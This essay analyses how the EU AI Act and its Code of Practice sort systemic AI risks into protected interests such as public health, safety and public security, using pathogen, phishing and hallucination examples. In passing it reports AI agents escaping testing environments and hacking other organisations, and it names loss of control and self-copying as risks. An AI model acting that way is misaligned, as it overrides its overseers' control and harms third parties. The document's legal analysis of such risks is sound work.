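# Sorting AI risks into legal categories of harm: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole

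## What the law protects and what AI risk lists contain

Part of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Companies that supply the most capable of these models must look for "systemic risks" and reduce them. The Act defines a systemic risk partly by whether it threatens public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. People who study AI risk tend instead to sort it by type of weapon (biological or nuclear, for example), by what a model can do (such as finding flaws in software) or by how it behaves (such as deceiving its overseers). Companies and regulators therefore have to work out which legal heading each entry on a risk list belongs under.

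### A pathogen, described four ways

A list of AI risks would put a model that helps someone make a pathogen under "biological weapons". That label does not settle the legal category under the Act, because a biological weapon is a means of doing harm and the legal definition depends on what is harmed. To get from the label to the legal category, we need to distinguish four terms that people often use interchangeably: source, scenario, harm and protected interest.

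If the model can explain how to grow a virus and work out why a batch failed, that ability is a risk source. The term comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which the European Commission published in July 2025 as a guide to complying with the Act. The Code's part on systemic risk, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines a source as any factor that might give rise to systemic risk, alone or together with other factors. A source can therefore exist before anyone has been harmed. The Code lists 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies in a model's behaviour and 13 features of its configuration and surroundings. Besides the biological know-how, the sources relevant to the pathogen case include how the company releases the model, whether outsiders can remove its safeguards, and how many people have the means and the motive to misuse it.

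A scenario describes how the sources could lead to an injury. In one scenario, a microbiologist with a grudge downloads the model, removes its refusals, uses its advice to fix the failures in a home laboratory and releases the virus at an airport. In another, a student with no bad intentions follows the same advice and lets a pathogen escape. Both scenarios involve the same capability, but almost everything else differs, including which precautions would have helped.

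Harm is the final outcome, such as people falling ill and dying, hospitals turning patients away, or businesses closing. Recital 5 of the Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, covers both material and immaterial harm, including physical, psychological, societal and economic harm.

The protected interest is what a statute names as worth protecting from that harm. An epidemic damages public health. The airport release is also an attack, so it threatens public security too, while the student's accident looks like a matter of safety. One source can therefore threaten several interests. Different sources can also threaten the same interest, since a model that gave millions of people bad medical advice would endanger public health without a weapon. The Code describes its five types of risk as "distinct but in some cases overlapping".

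The separation matters because of how the Act defines risk. Article 3(2), whose current wording appears in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. A capability has neither a probability nor a severity, so two models with the same score on a virology test pose different risks if one is open only to vetted laboratories and the other is free for anyone to download. Knowing only the protected interest is just as little use to an engineer, who cannot run a test called "public health" on a model before release but can test whether it solves laboratory problems. A workable risk assessment has to connect the harm, where the law starts, to the source, where technical testing starts.

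Official texts also mix the four. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page reproduces the Act's list of systemic risks. The list starts with outcomes such as major accidents and disruption of critical sectors, moves to weapons, then to capabilities such as offensive hacking, then to behaviour such as models copying themselves, and returns to outcomes with discrimination and lost privacy. The Code includes "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) both as a capability in its list of sources and as a risk in itself. Press accounts mix categories too. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) gave biological incidents, cyber offences, manipulation and "threats to basic rights" as examples of large-scale harms the rules cover. Basic rights are something the law protects, whereas the other three are ways of doing damage, including damage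 to rights.

### Who must assess what

The duties fall on the model's provider, meaning the company or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. They apply even if the provider is based outside the EU. All providers of general-purpose models must do some paperwork, but the systemic-risk rules bind only those whose models have high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetical steps). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. The experts who chaired the drafting of this part of the Code assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be covered, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold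 within a few years.

Article 55 gives these providers four duties. They must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, "including their sources", whether these stem from the model's development, its release or its use
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
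- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intrusion and theft

The assessment duty is the one that calls for a classification, but Article 55 does not supply one. It requires providers to assess systemic risks. Under Article 3(65), such a risk may involve harm to one of the five interests and must meet further conditions, including being specific to high-impact capabilities. Neither article specifies whether a provider should examine risks involving viruses, elections or power stations.

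Article 56 leaves that job to codes of practice. The AI Office must aim to ensure that the codes cover, among other issues, the identification of "the type and nature" of systemic risks, with their sources where appropriate. The European Commission's *Recital 116* page adds that codes should help to establish a "risk taxonomy", an ordered list of kinds of risk. The Code follows this wording closely. Its first appendix has separate parts on the types, nature and sources of risk, and a fourth part naming particular risks that every signatory must examine. The drafters used the five interests from the Act's definition as the "types" and put weapons and capabilities under "sources".

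### The five interests and the four specified risks

Article 3 of the Act contains dozens of definitions, and none of the five interests is among them. In rough terms they are:

- Public health: the health of a population, which an epidemic would damage.
- Safety: people's protection from physical danger, including accidents and equipment that fails.
- Public security: the protection of a state and its inhabitants from attack and serious crime.
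- Fundamental rights: the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination.
- Society as a whole: the broadest heading, for damage to things people hold in common, such as democratic elections.

To help providers look for risks under these headings, the Code gives a long list of examples, including major accidents, public mental health, economic security, non-human welfare, concentration of power and sexual images made without consent. The list does not indicate which examples belong under which heading.

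The specified systemic risks are the four that every signatory has to assess:

- CBRN: a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for instance by making a weapon much easier to build.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
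- Harmful manipulation: a model enables someone to distort, by persuasion or deception, what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

The upper list contains things that can be harmed, while the lower list contains events and conditions that might lead to harm. Only the entry on manipulation includes any of the five interests by name, in a remark that such capabilities could undermine fundamental rights. For the other three entries, the reader has to work out the connection. This is much harder for loss of control than for the pathogen, because a model that nobody can shut down has not yet injured anyone, and what it would harm depends on what it does next.

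### The legal force of the Code

The duties in Article 55 are mandatory, but a provider can choose whether to follow the Code. It may rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act, or it may use other adequate means, which the Commission then assesses.

Signatories to the Code do not get a "presumption of conformity", which would mean that regulators take adherence to the Code as proof of compliance with the Act. The Act reserves that presumption for harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. CSET (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, incorrectly said that signatories would have it. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the EU law that amended the Act in July 2026, rules the presumption out in recital 41, which describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". The same law removed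 the Commission's power to approve a code formally and so give it general validity across the EU. The Commission now only assesses whether a code adequately covers the Act's obligations and publishes the result.

Signing still has practical advantages. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they keep to the Code. Companies that don't sign must report what they do instead and explain why it is enough, for example through a gap analysis comparing their measures with the Code's. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. Through a gap analysis, a company that refused to sign, as Meta announced it would, can still end up measuring itself against the four specified risks.

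### What depends on the sorting

How much choice a signatory has over assessing a risk depends on how the Code classifies that risk. Four specified risks are included in the assessment automatically. For other risks, the signatory lists those its model might pose to the five interests, examines their nature and sources, and decides which are systemic.

The pathogen case therefore counts as a systemic risk automatically, because it falls under CBRN. A model might also worsen its users' mental health, and the provider has to consider this because public mental health is among the Code's examples. But if the provider concludes that much weaker models carry the same danger, the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and no longer counts as systemic. The provider then doesn't have to develop scenarios for it, test for it or decide whether it is acceptable. This follows from the wording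 of the Act's definition, which limits systemic risk to what the most advanced models make possible. People who think chatbots do more damage to teenagers than to biosecurity will object that it puts the lesser danger first.

Before release, a signatory must decide whether each risk it has identified is acceptable, and the rules for this also differ between specified and other risks. For specified risks, it must use risk tiers, which are measurable levels defined by what the model can do, and at least one tier must be above the model's present level. In the pathogen case, a tier might be the point at which a novice, with the model's help, completes laboratory steps that otherwise need an expert. For other risks, the signatory may choose different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

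The Code draws no such line between the five interests. A danger to public health and a danger to fundamental rights go through the same steps once the provider has identified them. The choice of interest still matters informally, because the provider has to estimate how severe the harm would be and needs a way to measure it. An epidemic can be measured in deaths, but there is no comparable count for a population that has stopped trusting its elections. A provider that considers only countable harm will underestimate the risk.

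The Commission's powers also depend on how a harm is classified. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the Act, it can demand a provider's documents and obtain access to the model, including its source code, to run evaluations. Article 93 lets it request mitigation measures where such an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". It cannot make that request on the basis of a harm that does not meet the definition of systemic risk. Providers that intentionally or negligently break the rules, or fail to comply with these demands, face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

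Anthropic and OpenAI may become the first test case. In the summer of 2026, both disclosed that AI agents had escaped testing environments and hacked other organisations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission was planning formal proceedings, though officially it had only sent requests for information. *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, from the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, noted that both companies have signed the Code. The incidents resemble two of the specified risks, loss of control and cyber offence. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could treat them as a failure of risk assessment. The companies could defend themselves by citing the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model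 reaches the market. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said the exemption ends when a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

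## When a risk counts as systemic under the AI Act

A danger to public health or fundamental rights can be serious and still fall outside the Act's rules on systemic risk, because harm to one of the five interests is only part of the definition in Article 3(65). Under the final wording, such harm may not even be necessary.

### The four conditions

The current text of the EU AI Act's *Article 3* sets four conditions. A systemic risk:

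- is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models"
- has a significant impact on the Union market
- has that impact because of the models' reach, or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on the five interests
- "can be propagated at scale across the value chain"

The European Union's July 2026 amendments did not change point 65 of Article 3 or Articles 51 to 55 on the classification of models and their providers' duties. In Article 3, they reworded the definition of a safety component and added definitions of small and mid-sized companies.

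The value chain runs from the company that makes a model, through the businesses that build products on it, to the people who use those products. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) calls spread along this chain "vertical". For example, a flaw in one model can appear at the same time in tax software and in a hospital's triage tool. The pathogen case fits this description less well, because the virus itself spreads from person to person and only the model's advice on how to make it passes along the value chain. The Code nevertheless has every signatory treat CBRN as a systemic risk, so its drafters must have thought the spread of such advice was enough.

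### From "and" to "or"

The drafts required a systemic risk to involve harm to at least one of the five interests. A negotiating text of 6 December 2023, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), described a risk with a significant impact on the internal market "due to its reach, and with" negative effects on the same five interests. The compromise text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), dated 26 January, kept those words. The version Parliament adopted on 13 March, which the Council of the European Union reproduced, changed them to "due to their reach, or due to". The January note says that lawyer-linguists, who check the wording of EU laws, still had to revise the text, so the change may have come from them.

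Under the adopted wording, dangers from models that few people use can count as systemic risks. Suppose a provider supplies a model with expert knowledge of virology to twenty laboratories, and an employee at one of them uses it to make a pathogen. Under the January wording, the provider could have argued that the risk was not systemic because a model with twenty customers has little reach. Under the adopted wording, the threat to public health alone can account for the market impact. Such cases are now plausible. In 2026 the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system, noted that several providers of frontier models feared their next models might be too powerful for unrestricted public access.

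The change also seems to let a risk count as systemic because of the model's reach, even if it harms none of the five interests. Suppose thousands of European firms use the same model for complex billing that only the most advanced models can handle, and a fault in its reasoning produces wrong invoices, costing the firms a great deal of money but injuring nobody. The January wording would have required someone to show that this also harmed one of the five interests, presumably society as a whole, but under the adopted wording the model's reach is enough. Some harm must still be possible, because Article 3(2) defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, but it could be purely commercial.

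Other readers of the definition have not drawn this conclusion. Hacker and colleagues condense it into three elements, the first being that the risk must be significant for something like health or fundamental rights, and they give reach no separate role. The Code also gives signatories a starting list of risks to the five interests, so a provider would have to bring in the billing fault through an example such as economic security. By contrast, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) summarise systemic risks as those specific to the most advanced models that can have a significant impact on the Union market, without mentioning the interests, though they quote the full definition a few pages later. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the point.

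### Bulk phishing under three readings of "specific to"

A systemic risk has to be "specific to" high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This phrase probably excludes more risks than the rest of the definition. Hacker and colleagues set out three ways of reading it. Each leads to a different classification of bulk phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent messages to huge numbers of people to obtain passwords or payments.

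One reading of the definition, that the *category* of risk must be specific to the most advanced models, seems too narrow. It would exclude bulk phishing, since older models can write fraudulent messages too. But older models can also give some help with cyber-attacks, disinformation and even bioterrorism, so providers would have almost nothing left to assess. It is hard to believe that legislators listed systemic risks in recital 110, including weapons and hacking, and then adopted a definition that excluded most of them.

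Under another reading, the test is the *level* of risk. An old category of harm can qualify if the most advanced models make the harm significantly more likely or more severe. Suppose a gang sends a million scam messages. When an older model writes them, 2,000 people hand over their bank details, and when a frontier model writes them, 2,200 do. If the average loss per victim stays the same, the risk has risen by 10%, which is probably too little to make it specific to the frontier model. Now suppose the frontier model works as an agent that looks up each target, imitates a colleague and answers follow-up questions, so that 20,000 people hand over their details. The risk is then ten times what it was with the older model, and the case for calling it systemic is strong.

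On this reading, a risk that is about the same for older and newer models is not systemic, however high it is. The first of those campaigns has 2,200 victims, but that alone would not make the risk systemic.

The broadest reading requires only that the most advanced models have the capability in question, even if weaker models have it too. Writing fluent text is such a capability, so both campaigns would qualify, as would many other problems with AI models, including large-scale discrimination and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact).

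Hacker and colleagues would like the law to be this open but conclude that the level reading prevails. In favour of that reading, they cite the definition of risk as probability combined with severity, and recital 110, under which systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities. Against the generous reading, they argue that Article 51 measures high-impact capabilities by benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense for abilities that every chatbot has. The wording of Article 3(64) also supports the level reading. If writing a plausible email were a high-impact capability, any small, old model that wrote equally good emails would "match" the most advanced ones, and the term would no longer distinguish between models.

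The level reading is the most sensible of the three, but it leaves a provider a lot of discretion, including over how broadly to describe the risk. If the risk is "fraudulent messages", phishing may show little increase from one model to the next. But if it is "intrusions into company networks", phishing is only the first step of an attack in which the newest models can also find the software flaw and write the code to exploit it. The European Systemic Risk Board's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier AI models* (2026) takes the broad view. It says that frontier models may significantly increase offensive capabilities, and that in the short to medium term the gains in speed, scale and accuracy will probably outweigh the benefits to defenders. The Code's entry on cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks. Plain bulk phishing is not sophisticated, but signatories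 have to assess the broader intrusion risk in any case.

Article 3(65) also does not specify which weaker model a provider should use as the baseline. If each release raises a risk by 20% over the one before, a provider that always compares with the previous release may never find a significant increase, even though after five releases the risk is about two and a half times what it was at the start.

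Hallucinations are even harder to classify, because the probability and the severity of harm can move in opposite directions. Hacker and colleagues cite measured error rates of 40% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4, both now long superseded, and note that rates tend to fall as models improve. This suggests that the risk is lower in the most advanced models and therefore not specific to them. But a better model may word its mistakes more convincingly and attach sources that look genuine, so that people are more likely to act on them. The net effect depends on the setting, and Hacker and colleagues see at best "a narrow road" to treating hallucinations as a systemic risk.

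### What counts as the Union market

Drafts of the definition referred to the "internal market", while the final text refers to the "Union market". The change probably means little, since *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act still uses the older term. The main disagreement is over whether an impact on the market has to be economic.

On the narrow reading, a risk counts as systemic only if it has an economic effect on the Union market. Hacker and colleagues trace this reading to the Act's origins in product-safety law and to its legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws to support the internal market. Other definitions in Article 3 support the same reading, since they use "Union market" for the place where companies supply their models. Bulk phishing would easily pass this test because victims lose money and banks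 have to deal with the claims. A campaign of AI-written messages that persuaded people to stay at home on election day might do more damage, but its effect on trade would be much harder to show.

Hacker and colleagues prefer a broad reading. They describe the Union market as a space created and regulated by law, with fundamental rights among its foundations, so serious damage to those rights also damages the market. They can point to Article 1, which lists protecting fundamental rights among the Act's aims, and to Article 3(65), under which a market impact can be "due to" negative effects on fundamental rights. They admit that this wording doesn't settle the matter, because someone still has to show a market impact.

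Both readings fit the text poorly. If every serious violation of rights automatically affected the market, the market condition would add nothing to the list of interests. If only commercial effects counted, naming fundamental rights and society as a whole would achieve little where the damage can't be measured in money. A provider can often avoid choosing between the two readings by tracing a harm's indirect economic effects. Hacker and colleagues do this for discrimination, arguing that biased hiring and lending keep workers out of suitable jobs and deny people credit. Most large harms would probably meet the market condition on that approach, although it is an odd way to explain what is wrong with discrimination. Hacker and colleagues want the EU to delete the market condition in the longer term. Until then, they suggest confirming in guidelines or a new recital that the impact need not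 be purely economic.

### Which models have high-impact capabilities

A provider has to deal with these questions only if its model has high-impact capabilities or the Commission has designated the model. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, taking into account criteria such as the number of business users.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. According to the January note from the Council of the European Union, this threshold was a compromise between the Council, which had wanted 10^26, and Parliament, which had wanted something lower than 10^25. Training compute is fairly easy to estimate in advance because it is typically proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) multiplied by the number of training examples.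 The threshold is a hundred times the 10^23 operations that the European Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

Compute is a rough guide to what a model can do. Hacker and colleagues warn that the compute threshold may miss smaller systems that are deeply embedded in critical infrastructure while catching large models that few people rely on. The Commission can adjust the threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, and can add other benchmarks and indicators.

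The Commission's guidelines explain how it will apply the presumption. They do not bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has passed or will pass the threshold, which may be before training has finished. With the notification, it can argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The burden of proof is on the provider, which should supply actual or forecast benchmark results and is strongly advised to add details such as the model's architecture, size and training methods. The further the model's compute exceeds the threshold, the more it counts against the provider's argument. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments.

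In the guidelines, the Commission also says it expects the level of capability that counts as high-impact to rise as models improve, so a score that puts a model among the most advanced one year may not do so the next.

Hacker and colleagues argue that high capability alone should not bring a model under the rules, because a very capable model with near-perfect guardrails might pose no systemic risk. The Commission disagrees and does not accept existing or planned mitigations as a reason for exemption. In its view, such a model still poses systemic risks, and the safeguards are part of how the provider meets its duty to reduce them.

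The Commission's position seems more workable, although the academics' approach fits the definition of risk, since good safeguards do make harm less likely. Under the academics' approach, a provider could escape the systemic-risk rules by building good safeguards, and would then have no duty under those rules to keep the safeguards working or to check whether users had found a way round them.

### Harm from weaker models

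Hacker and colleagues consider it a conceptual error to tie systemic risk to the most advanced models. They argue that less advanced models can also do serious damage that spreads along the value chain. Their examples include image generators well behind the frontier that people use to make fake nude pictures of real women and girls, and older AI in banks that keeps failing. Bulk phishing with an old model is a similar case.

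Article 3(65) limits systemic risk to risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, so it does not cover everything dangerous about AI. A good argument for this limit is that it focuses regulation where precautions can make more difference. If criminals can already run a phishing campaign with a free, older model, making the newest model refuse will prevent little fraud. Precautions can do more when the newest models offer help that may not be available elsewhere for a while. A narrow rule also spares smaller companies the cost of assessments designed for the largest ones.

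Other parts of the Act deal with some of the harm from weaker models. The Digital Omnibus added a ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Regardless of how advanced the underlying model is, the ban covers systems built for that purpose, as well as those where such images are a foreseeable result and the safeguards are inadequate. The Act covers hallucinations less well. It requires risk management for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, but Hacker and colleagues point out that many ordinary uses of chatbots are not in that class.

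Whether a risk counts as systemic can also change over time, a difficulty that Hacker and colleagues call the "moving target problem". An older model may no longer rank among the most advanced once newer ones overtake it, even though the same people still use it for the same things. Even if the rules still cover that model, a particular risk may stop being specific to high-impact capabilities once ordinary models have the same capabilities. The European Systemic Risk Board expects malicious actors to obtain models comparable to those that companies now keep under control, whether by theft, leaks, open access or developing their own. The legal duties could therefore weaken at about the time a dangerous capability reaches the people most likely to abuse it. The counter-argument is that a provider's precautions do the most good before release, because the original provider can do little about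 a model once its files are circulating freely.

The Commission can partly close this gap by designating a less capable model because of its impact. But this power fits poorly with the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. The provider of a widely used but less capable model would have to assess and reduce systemic risks, even though, on a strict reading, the model might not have any.

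Hacker and colleagues propose separating the two issues. The Act would define systemic risk by the scale of the harm and how far it can spread, and a separate rule would limit the duties to certain models, based on compute, benchmark scores, release date or the size of the company. They present this mainly as a clarification, and small providers could remain exempt. But the change would be substantial for the largest providers, because a company with a frontier model would have to assess the full risk of bulk phishing, including fraud that an older model could have enabled just as well.

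## Public health, safety and public security

The AI Act doesn't define public health, safety or public security, so a provider has to take their meanings from health law, product-safety law and court cases about the free movement of people. The provider has to do this carefully, because the EU's courts interpret a term according to its context and purpose. For example, the meaning of "public security" in a case about whether Germany can expel a drug dealer is good but not conclusive evidence of its meaning in the AI Act.

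### Public health

Article 168 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union directs EU action towards improving public health, preventing physical and mental illness, and removing dangers to physical and mental health. Public health therefore includes mental illness. It also includes harms that don't spread from person to person, since the same article allows EU measures on tobacco and alcohol abuse. Smoking is a public health problem because one kind of product injures a great many people, even though each is harmed individually.

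The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2371* (2022), which dates from the COVID-19 pandemic, covers a narrower group of dangers that it calls serious cross-border threats to health. Such a threat:

- is life-threatening or otherwise a serious hazard to health
- has a biological, chemical, environmental or unknown origin
- spreads, or carries a significant risk of spreading, across borders between member states
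- may need coordination at EU level

These conditions determine when the EU activates its health emergency arrangements, so they are too narrow to define public health in the AI Act. National governments still manage health crises at home, and if contaminated water poisoned a whole city, public health would suffer even if nobody in another country fell ill. The list of origins also omits radiological and nuclear dangers, which are half of the Code's CBRN category, because other EU rules deal with ionising radiation. Fallout from a radioactive bomb would still harm public health. Cyber-attacks are missing from the list as well.

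The regulation is more helpful on indirect harm. In recital 24, the European Parliament and Council note that COVID-19 put so much pressure on hospitals that it delayed care for people with other conditions, such as cancer and mental health problems. A danger can therefore damage public health by making people ill or by stopping health services from treating people who are already ill.

### Does "public" qualify "safety"?

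Product-safety law protects individual users. Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation of 2023, a product is safe if its normal or reasonably foreseeable use presents no risk, or only minimal risks that are acceptable given a high level of consumer protection. A heater that electrocutes three owners can fail this test, although three deaths would be too few to notice in a country's health statistics.

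The AI Act uses "safety" in a similar way. Its current definition of a safety component refers to the "health and safety of persons or property", so a fire that destroys an empty warehouse is a safety matter. The amended definition comes from the Digital Omnibus, officially the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to Recital 7 of that law, a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Components that serve only convenience, efficiency or better performance do not have a safety function.

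Article 3(65) lists "safety" between "public health" and "public security". Recital 110, on the European Commission's page, has "public health and safety", which could mean public health and public safety. If "safety" in Article 3(65) also meant public safety, a danger would have to threaten the population at large, and a fault that injured machine operators one at a time might not count.

The German version of the Act makes it unlikely that "safety" here means public safety. Ukrow's (2025) legal commentary on Article 3, *Verordnung der EU über Künstliche Intelligenz (KI-VO)*, quotes the list as "die öffentliche Gesundheit, die Sicherheit, die öffentliche Sicherheit". German uses the same word, *Sicherheit*, for safety and security, so if the second item meant public safety, the list would name the same interest twice in a row. All language versions of an EU law are equally authentic, and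 the Court of Justice compares them when one is unclear.

English texts can also blur the distinction between "public safety" and "public security". A document in the archive of GUARDINT, a research project on intelligence oversight, quotes a 2009 judgment against Italy in which the Court of Justice listed the Treaty articles that allow exceptions in situations affecting "public safety". Several of those articles use the words "public security" instead. If EU translators treat the two phrases as equivalent, it would be odd to include both in a list, as in "public safety, public security".

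Elsewhere in the Act, "safety" usually appears without "public". Recital 7, which the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter I* reproduces, refers to "public interests as regards health, safety and fundamental rights". In that phrase, protecting each person's safety is itself a public interest. Recital 110 can be read the same way, since "public health and safety" may mean public health and, separately, safety. Even if the phrase did mean public safety, a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it.

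On balance, "safety" in Article 3(65) covers harm to individuals and their property. Not every faulty product is therefore a systemic risk, because the definition's other conditions, including tests of scale, still apply. Reading "safety" as "public safety" would only add another test of scale.

### Public security in free-movement cases

EU citizens may live in any member state, but governments can restrict that right on grounds of public policy, public security or public health. The Court of Justice has therefore had to decide many times what public security includes.

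The Court of Justice's judgment in *Land Baden-Württemberg v Panagiotis Tsakouridis* (2010) is a useful example. Tsakouridis, a Greek citizen, was born in Germany and lived there for most of his life, apart from periods working on Rhodes. In 2007 a Stuttgart court convicted him on eight counts of dealing in large quantities of drugs as part of an organised group and sentenced him to six and a half years in prison. The regional authorities then decided that he had lost his right to live in Germany. Because he might have had more than ten years' residence, they needed "imperative grounds of public security" to justify that decision.

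The administrative court in Stuttgart ruled against the authorities. It held that public security covered only the internal and external security of the state, and that a drug dealer did not threaten the state's existence or the survival of its population. A higher German court asked the Court of Justice whether the term was that narrow.

The Court of Justice agreed that public security covers internal and external security, but did not limit it to threats to the state's existence. Drawing on earlier cases, it included threats to the functioning of institutions and essential public services, to the survival of the population, to foreign relations and to military interests. It added that organised drug dealing could become intense enough to directly threaten "the calm and physical security" of a large part of the population. It left the German courts to decide whether Tsakouridis's conduct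 was serious enough.

The reference to essential services goes back to *Campus Oil* (1984). Ireland had required importers of petroleum products to buy part of their supplies at a fixed price from the country's only refinery, which the state owned. The Court accepted that this could be a matter of public security, because institutions, essential services and even the survival of the inhabitants depend on petroleum. Public security can therefore be at stake even when there is no attacker or criminal, so it is wider than the rough definition of protection from attack and serious crime.

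The Court went further in *P.I.* (2012), the case of a man whom a German court had convicted of sexually abusing a child. The Court held that governments may treat the serious crimes listed in Article 83 of the Treaty as threats to public security when someone commits them in an especially grave way. That list includes terrorism, arms trafficking and computer crime. A journal article on the judgment, *Restricting Union citizens’ residence rights on grounds of public security* (2013), highlights the "wide definition" that the Court adopted.

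### From an exception to a protected interest

Courts interpret exceptions to free movement strictly because each one lets a government limit a right that individuals have under the Treaty. In Article 3(65), by contrast, the term "public security" helps to determine which dangers a company must look for. A company could still argue for the strict meaning, on the grounds that the same words should mean the same thing throughout EU law and that a business facing large fines needs to know where its duties end.

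This argument is weak, because most of the strictness in *Tsakouridis* comes from words that the AI Act doesn't use. The Court of Justice attributed the need for a particularly serious threat to the requirement of "imperative grounds". The EU's free-movement directive also requires a government to base an expulsion on the conduct of the individual concerned, and doesn't allow general prevention as a justification. That limit can't carry over to the AI Act, because general prevention is the whole purpose of a systemic-risk assessment. The underlying idea of internal and external security can carry over, and the Court had already read it broadly. Advocate General Yves Bot had proposed extending it further, to serious threats to any fundamental interest of society.

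Public security also appears to have a broad meaning in the AI Act itself. Recital 110 names "public and economic security" together, whereas the free-movement directive forbids governments to invoke public security for economic ends. The definitions of law enforcement in Article 3 include preventing threats to public security, so the term applies to everyday police work as well as national defence.

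The directive refers to public security "as defined by Member States", which leaves the definition partly to national governments. A model provider cannot work with 27 definitions, because Article 55 requires it to assess risks at EU level. It will have to rely on the common core in the Court's case law and, to be safe, use the broader definition where governments disagree.

Even on a broad reading, public security does not cover every crime. In free-movement law, ordinary crime comes under "public policy", a related ground that Article 3(65) does not include. In *Tsakouridis*, organised drug dealing was clearly a matter of public policy, but it became a matter of public security only at a certain intensity. The same distinction would probably apply to fraud with AI-written messages. Defrauding a few thousand people would be a property crime, but a campaign that stopped people from trusting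 any message from their bank or hospital might disrupt essential services and so threaten public security.

### The national security exclusion

Under the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. Article 2(3) of the AI Act therefore leaves national powers in this field untouched. It also excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to recital 24, an excluded system falls under the Act if it is also used for other purposes, such as law enforcement or public security.

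The drafters evidently saw national security and public security as different, but the two overlap. Under *Tsakouridis*, public security includes external security and military interests. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about phone and internet records, the Court of Justice described national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society. It gave terrorism as an example of a threat and treated national security as more important than public security. The two therefore differ largely in degree, and a terrorist attack with a pathogen would threaten both.

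Article 3(65) covers even the gravest dangers. The exclusion in Article 2(3) depends on what an AI system is used for, not on which interest it might harm. The Act does not apply to a system that a defence ministry commissions solely to plan military operations, even if it is built on a frontier model. But if the same model is also on general sale, its provider must still assess whether criminals or a hostile government could use it against a power grid. If the gravest dangers were excluded, a provider would, oddly, have to consider attacks that caused moderate disruption but could ignore those that might bring down the state. That reading would also fit badly with the 2009 judgment in the GUARDINT archive, in which the Court held that measures for a country's security are not entirely outside EU law just because the country is responsible for them.

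A model that a company builds solely for an army is a harder case because Article 2(3) refers to systems, whereas the duties in Article 55 attach to models. The provider would probably argue that the duties don't apply because it has never placed the model on the EU market.

The exclusion's largest practical effect is probably on access to information. National intelligence agencies may know which groups are planning attacks and where a grid is weakest, but they don't have to share this with the Commission or with an AI company. EU health law has a similar exception, confirmed in recital 12 of the 2022 regulation, under which no country has to supply information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. A provider estimating the probability of an attack on public security may therefore lack the best evidence.

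### An engineered pathogen

An outbreak of an engineered virus would threaten public health whoever caused it. The 2022 regulation covers communicable diseases and threats of unknown origin, so health authorities can respond before they know whether an outbreak is deliberate, accidental or natural.

Whether a harm threatens public security depends more on its scale than on anyone's motive. The accidental release in the earlier example remains a safety matter if only the student falls ill. But if the virus spreads until hospitals and police can no longer function, the accident threatens public health and public security as well. It then endangers essential services and perhaps the survival of the population, both of which *Tsakouridis* includes under public security.

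Signatories to the Code have to assess the risk either way, but the overlap should affect how they estimate its severity. A provider that thinks only of public health will count infections and deaths, and may overlook what happens when too few nurses, police officers or electricity workers are well enough to work.

### A cyber-attack that cuts power to hospitals

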